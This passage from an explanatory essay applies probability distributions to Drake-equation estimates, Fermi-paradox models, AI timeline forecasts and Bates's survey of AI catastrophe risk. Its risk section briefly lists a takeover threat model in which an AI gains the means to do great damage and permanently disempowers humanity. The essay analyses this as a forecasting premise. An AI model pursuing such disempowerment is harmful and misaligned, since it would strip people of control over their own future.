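Lumina tried to reproduce the 52 percent but got 48 and could not explain the gap. It took the standard deviation of 50 to be in natural log units, which is about 22 orders of magnitude, and this probably explains the difference. The same calculation with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude gives 52 percent.

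For the galaxy, the argument doesn't depend on the extreme distribution. An empty galaxy would be unremarkable even if the chance of being alone were only 10 or 20 percent. With a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude, that chance would be about 41 percent.

The figure for the observable universe is much more sensitive to the assumptions. With 10 orders of magnitude, it drops from 38 percent to about 8 percent, and if life starts on even 16 percent of habitable planets, it drops to zero. This is because even the lowest values of the other six factors multiply to one civilization per 100,000 galaxies like ours, and the observable universe has enough stars for tens of billions of such galaxies.

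The distribution is also skewed toward low values of *fl*, which raises the estimated probability that we are alone. A share of planets can't exceed 1, so widening the distribution of the rate adds very low values of *fl* without adding high ones to balance them. Suppose chemists discovered that life might also start by a second route of unknown speed. They would be more uncertain about the rate, but they should think life more common, since a second route can only help. A modeler who widened the distribution and left the median at 1 would conclude that life is rarer.

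The factors may also be correlated, as Sandberg and colleagues point out in a footnote. This matters a good deal in the toy galaxy. If all nine factors always took the same value, the expected number of civilizations would be 5,120 instead of 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be 28 percent instead of 21. Correlation matters less in the second Drake calculation, because most of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which life starts. That rate has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.6 for the other six factors together, or 4.9 if they all rise and fall together.

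### Nearly empty or nearly full

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a similar pessimism without estimating seven factors. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) They picture the galaxy as a set of seats, such as planets, that civilizations can occupy. If λ is the rate at which civilizations appear in empty seats, divided by the rate at which existing ones die out, the occupied share eventually settles at:

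*F* = λ / (1 + λ)

They give λ a log-uniform distribution because nobody knows even its order of magnitude. If it runs from 10⁻²⁰ to 10²⁰, the occupied share has only a 10 percent chance of lying between 1 and 99 percent. The remaining 90 percent is split evenly between an almost empty galaxy and an almost full one.

Kipping and Lewis rule out a galaxy full of civilizations because we see no others, and because Earth had none for most of its history. They say optimists therefore have a fine-tuning problem, because λ must fall in a narrow band, no higher than about 1 but well above 1 divided by the number of stars in a survey (typically 1,000 to 10,000).

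How narrow the band looks depends on how low λ can go, and Kipping and Lewis say there is no sensible lower limit. If λ is 10⁻³⁰, a search of every star in the galaxy has about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of success. If it is 10⁻¹⁰, the same search should find about ten civilizations. They consider both values compatible with what we know, so a firm lower limit would help the optimists' case by ruling out the very small values.

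They also describe some ways to avoid this conclusion. The galaxy may not have reached a stable state yet, for instance because someone is colonizing it now, although we would then have to be living during a fairly brief transition. Or most of the universe may already be colonized, and we live in a region the colonists haven't reached. The pessimism doesn't extend to simple life, because microbes on nearly every Earth-like planet would be consistent with everything astronomers have seen.

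Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, had already proposed a prior that allows far smaller probabilities, because nobody knows how many conditions intelligence requires. This prior favors the view that we are isolated, but Lacki warns against being confident of that.

### Does our own existence count?

In these calculations, our own existence does not count as evidence about how common life is. The standard reason, which the physicist Brandon Carter gave in 1983, is that anyone who asks how common life is must live on a planet where life arose, however rare such planets are.

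Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, disagree. They follow Daniel Whitmire, who compares the problem to a coin that has landed heads many times in a row. To judge whether the coin is fair, one asks how probable the run was before the tosses, even though it has already happened. Similarly, they argue that the existence of a civilization is evidence against a theory that makes any civilization extremely improbable.

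If *x* is the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ˣ. Baak and Snoek exclude values of *x* below 0.051, where that chance is less than 5 percent. Before that exclusion, their rerun of the 2018 model gives a 48 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 26 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, in line with the narrower spread of 22 orders of magnitude. The exclusion lowers those chances to 32 percent and 2.4 percent.

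The 2.4 percent follows almost directly from cutting out values of *x* below 0.051. "Alone" means that *x* is below 1, so the cut leaves only a small part of the distribution that counts as alone. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that statisticians and philosophers dispute the premise.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) derive the same formula from a more general treatment but reach a weaker conclusion, that our existence counts only against theories that make it unlikely for any observer to arise anywhere. The disagreement is then about how much of the universe to count. Baak and Snoek count only the observable universe, but Kipping and Lewis point out that the whole universe appears to be much larger. If it has a thousand times as many habitable planets, the lower limit on *x* is a thousand times lower, and Baak and Snoek's 2.4 percent becomes about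 7 percent. If the universe is infinite, there is no lower limit.

Other rules for reasoning about one's own existence favor crowded universes much more strongly. Brewer and colleagues show that under one such rule, a person who knew only their own memories would be 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They regard that as a reason to reject the rule.

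Life appeared on Earth within about half a billion years, which is modest evidence that it starts easily. In a simplified version of the model, with a window of 10 billion years, the best-fitting rate is about two origins per billion years. That rate makes the early start only about seven times as likely as a vanishingly small rate does. A factor of seven makes little difference to a distribution that spans dozens of orders of magnitude.

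A second, independent origin of life would be far stronger evidence, because our existence did not depend on it. Lumina calculates that discovering microbes on Saturn's moon Titan would cut the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 48.5 percent to 6.6 percent.

### Too far away to notice

We could also hear nothing from a galaxy that contains other civilizations. The Drake equation estimates how many there are, but not how far away they are or whether their signals reach us while we are listening.

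Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, add both. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random, in either direction, between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "space age". They calculate the chance that at least one signal from within 500 light-years has reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which anyone could have received it.

With numbers loosely based on Earth's history and civilizations that stay detectable for 1,000 years on average, the chance is 23 percent within 500 light-years and 0.2 percent within 100. If intelligent species are much less likely to die out, the upper limit on the 500-light-year chance rises close to 100 percent. That limit falls to 43 percent if they also stay detectable for only 100 years.

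Because single scenarios vary so much, Spahn and Teufl drew 100,000 at random. They let the average wait for life range from 1 million to 10 billion years, a spread of four orders of magnitude rather than 50. Even with a high share of habitable planets, the median chance of contact so far was below 42 percent. It was below 6 percent when planets took about as long as Earth to produce a space age. They conclude that if Earth is typical, there is probably no paradox. The silence is then unsurprising even though life is fairly common, so this argument doesn't need the disputed distribution for the origin of life. The result is still sensitive to the 500-light-year range, which they call arbitrary but generous, because a longer range would raise the chance of contact.

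The median is also the wrong summary for judging how surprising the silence is, because the overall chance of contact is the mean across all the scenarios. If 51 percent of the scenarios gave a 40 percent chance of contact and the rest made it certain, the median would be 40 percent, but the mean would be about 69 percent.

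## What do distributions change in forecasts about AI?

Forecasters often estimate when AI will reach some level of ability by dividing the remaining progress by its speed, and using the average speed gives a date that is too early. Suppose a milestone needs 12 more doublings of capability, and progress will run at either two or six doublings a year, with equal probability. The average speed is four doublings a year, which gives an estimate of three years. But the milestone will take either six years or two, so the average time is four years.

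The error disappears if the forecaster averages doubling times instead of speeds. Doubling times of six months and two months average four months, and at that rate 12 doublings take four years, which is the correct average. Using the average speed causes a different error in forecasts of how capable AI will be on a fixed date. After two years, capability will have grown either 16-fold or 4,096-fold, an average of 2,056-fold, but the average speed gives only 256-fold.

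### Why forecasters report medians

If there is also a 10 percent chance that progress stops before the milestone, the mean time to reach it becomes infinite, because one of the values in the average is infinite. This happens however small the chance is, as long as it is above zero. The median is still finite: if the other 90 percent is split evenly between two years and six, the median is six years.

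This is why forecasters usually give medians and other percentiles. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50 percent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 percent chance by 2085. These percentiles imply a mean of 2035 or later, and possibly far later, because they don't limit how long after 2085 it could happen.

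### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates a leading AI company as it hands over more and more of its research to AI. Its main milestones are:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** an AI that makes all the company's human researchers obsolete.
- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI:** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
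- **Superintelligence:** an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks.

The forecast for the Automated Coder starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates a "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. The modelers guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches that length. They adjust for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last.

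Monte Carlo simulation turns the uncertain inputs into many possible trajectories. In some, superintelligence arrives within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more computing power. With Lifland's inputs, the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year was 26 percent, a figure that a single run on average inputs could not have produced.

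According to the AI Futures Project, only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland also adjusts the output by hand. He moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had good reason to make this informal allowance for structural uncertainty, because the group's median for coding automation had just moved three to five years later when it replaced its earlier model. Improvements to the model changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did.

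### A most likely year is not a median

The earlier model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the new model came out, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, compared the old most likely year with the new medians. The AI Futures Project objected to this comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

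Comparing 2027 with mid-2032 exaggerates the change. Those dates are more than five years apart, but Lifland's own median for a similar coding milestone had been 2030, so it moved by about two and a half years. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, just as the most likely cost of GAO's aircraft program was below its median cost.

Scenarios can also end too early because of how people write them. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each most likely to take one month but taking two on average. If the writer gives every step its most likely length, the scenario lasts ten months. But if the steps' lengths follow a gamma distribution (a common choice for waiting times), the most likely total is 19 months.

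### One input that moves the date by 21 years

The AI 2027 model also used distributions, but a critic who went through its code in 2025 objected mainly to its structure. The forecasters had put about 40 percent of their probability on exponential growth in the time horizon and another 40 percent on faster-than-exponential growth. The critic fitted two such faster curves closely to the same data. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The simulation also set the current time horizon at 15 minutes in every run, although METR's measurements had wide error bars.

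The forecasters agreed that a graph they had posted did not represent a typical run, and they withdrew one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. They defended another disputed estimate as a guess that was better than nothing.

A small change in the shape of the curve can change a forecast by years. If 12 doublings take six months each, the total is six years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the total is 3.6 years. If each takes 10 percent more, it is 10.7 years. Early data may not be precise enough to tell these cases apart.

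The December 2025 model has an input for this, and Thomas Kwa of METR found that it alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa therefore built a smaller model, with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no time horizon, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It tracks *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Humans do only the remaining tasks, so their labor goes further by a factor of:

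1 / (1 − *f*)

When *f* is high, averaging it before applying this formula can give a much lower factor. If *f* is equally likely to be 90 or 99 percent, the factor is 10 or 100, with an average of 55. Using the average *f* of 94.5 percent gives a factor of only about 18.

Kwa gave each input an independent triangular distribution, and the median date for automating 99 percent of AI research was 2032. The two inputs that matter most are how quickly further software improvements get harder to find and how much progress it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa found that the date moves past 2036 only if both are unfavorable.

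The simulations rarely combine unfavorable values for both inputs because they assume the inputs are independent. If each input has a 10 percent chance of being that unfavorable, both will be in 1 percent of the simulations. But if one underlying fact drives both, such as AI research being harder than it looks, the chance could be as high as 10 percent. The distributions also have fixed ends, so the simulations never include a value outside the range Kwa chose.

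Kwa's date is close to the one Lifland gave in December, but the agreement is weak confirmation. METR describes Kwa's inputs as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around, and Kwa's model is a simplified version of the larger one. Kwa doubts that anyone can test it on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives to the time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady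 rate and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂(19 / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. But the current uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower limit, while Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 on average. With the same doubling time, an uplift of 1.04 gives 44 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13.

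If those two values were equally likely, the average wait would be 29 months. Plugging in the average uplift of 2.52 gives 18 months, which is almost a year too short.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

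The forecasts moved much further in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

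METR's estimate also casts doubt on the inputs Kwa chose in February. According to Lifland and colleagues, it implies that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In Kwa's model, automation speeds up software progress by:

(1 / (1 − *f*))^α

α measures how much research depends on labor, and Kwa's range for it goes up to 0.35. Even with α at 0.35, a factor of 1.7 requires *f* to be about 78 percent, and Kwa's range for January was 25 to 50 percent. In the model, *f* can reach 78 percent by November only if α, the starting value of *f* and the speed of automation are all at or near the favorable ends of their ranges. At the low end of METR's estimate, though, an *f* of about 45 percent would be enough. Kwa's inputs therefore look too cautious for Anthropic, but METR's range is too wide to rule them out.

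Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but disputes how the AI Futures Model uses it. The model treats the step from superhuman AI research to expertise in every field as one more milestone for AI research. People who expect slower progress often think this step depends on something else, such as collecting data in other fields. If they are right, we can infer little from faster AI research about when AI will match experts in every field, and widening the distributions on the model's existing inputs would not fix that problem.

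### Can uncertainty make AI less dangerous?

Forecasts of AI risk raise a different problem, because their output is already a probability. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen, and multiplied their probabilities. The health economist Alex Bates adapted these steps for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step, assuming that human-level AI is invented and that the earlier steps have happened.

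| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97.2% |
| AI that shares human goals is much harder to build than AI that does not | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the means to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

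The six averages multiply to 18.7 percent. Bates then borrowed a method from the Fermi paradox paper by Sandberg and colleagues. For each step he picked one person's answer at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. His headline figure for the risk was 1.6 percent.

That figure is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies all *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results is 9.65 percent. The choice of mean mattered for the contest because the Future Fund, whose estimate was 15 percent, regarded a move below 7 percent as a major change.

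Several readers objected that a probability used for betting has to be the arithmetic mean. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. Someone who takes many such bets will win 25 percent of them, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9 percent. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet earns $5 on average, but someone who believed the 9 percent figure would turn it down. Bates replied that either mean was defensible and that he had only a weak preference for the geometric one. The objection is right for the overall chance of a single event. The geometric mean can be defended for pooling several forecasters' opinions, but that is a different task from averaging over possible worlds.

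Most of the drop from 18.7 to 1.6 percent comes from the choice of mean, although Bates attributes it to uncertainty that single numbers leave out. The averages in the table are also geometric means of odds, which pull high probabilities up and low ones down. For example, answers of 50 and 99 percent have an arithmetic mean of 74.5 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 91 percent. This raises most of the averages for the steps and then lowers the average of the final results. With arithmetic means throughout, the six averages multiply to 9.74 percent, and the simulation's mean is almost the same, at 9.65 percent. The small difference comes from random sampling and unanswered questions.

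Bates's model differs from the Fermi paradox example because the quantity of interest is the product of the inputs, so average inputs give the right answer as long as the steps are independent. In the toy galaxy, average inputs gave the right expected number of civilizations but the wrong chance of an empty galaxy.

A person's answers to the six questions may not be independent. Suppose one person answers 10 percent to all six and another answers 99 percent. Multiplying each person's answers gives total risks of one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Mixing their answers at random, as Bates did, gives a mean of 2.6 percent. The difference was smaller in the real survey, where multiplying each person's own answers gives a mean of 17.3 percent instead of 9.65 percent, although unanswered questions may explain part of the gap. Reordering the values in a SIP likewise breaks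 their link to the other inputs.

The 1.6 percent figure is also sensitive to a few very low answers. When Bates removed the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question, the figure rose to about 7 percent.

Bates considers the spread of the results more important than any average, because the spread should affect what people fund. He compares this to owning a house that may have been wired by a bad electrician, where finding out who did the wiring is more useful than knowing the average risk of fire.

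A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 million, its chance is equally likely to be 1 or 49 percent, and protection that removes the risk costs $10 million. The average risk is 25 percent, so without further information the best choice is to buy the protection. Someone who could learn the true risk would buy it only if the risk were 49 percent, and would face an average cost of $5.5 million. The information is therefore worth up to $4.5 million. It would be worth nothing if the risk were already known to be 25 percent.

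This applies to AI only if the spread in the survey answers reflects different possible worlds that research could tell apart. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* collected only one number per question from each person. Someone who answers 50 percent may believe that the outcome is a coin toss nobody can predict, or that the problem is either easy or nearly hopeless and research could show which. The first belief gives no reason to fund research and the second gives a strong one, but the survey records both as 50 percent.
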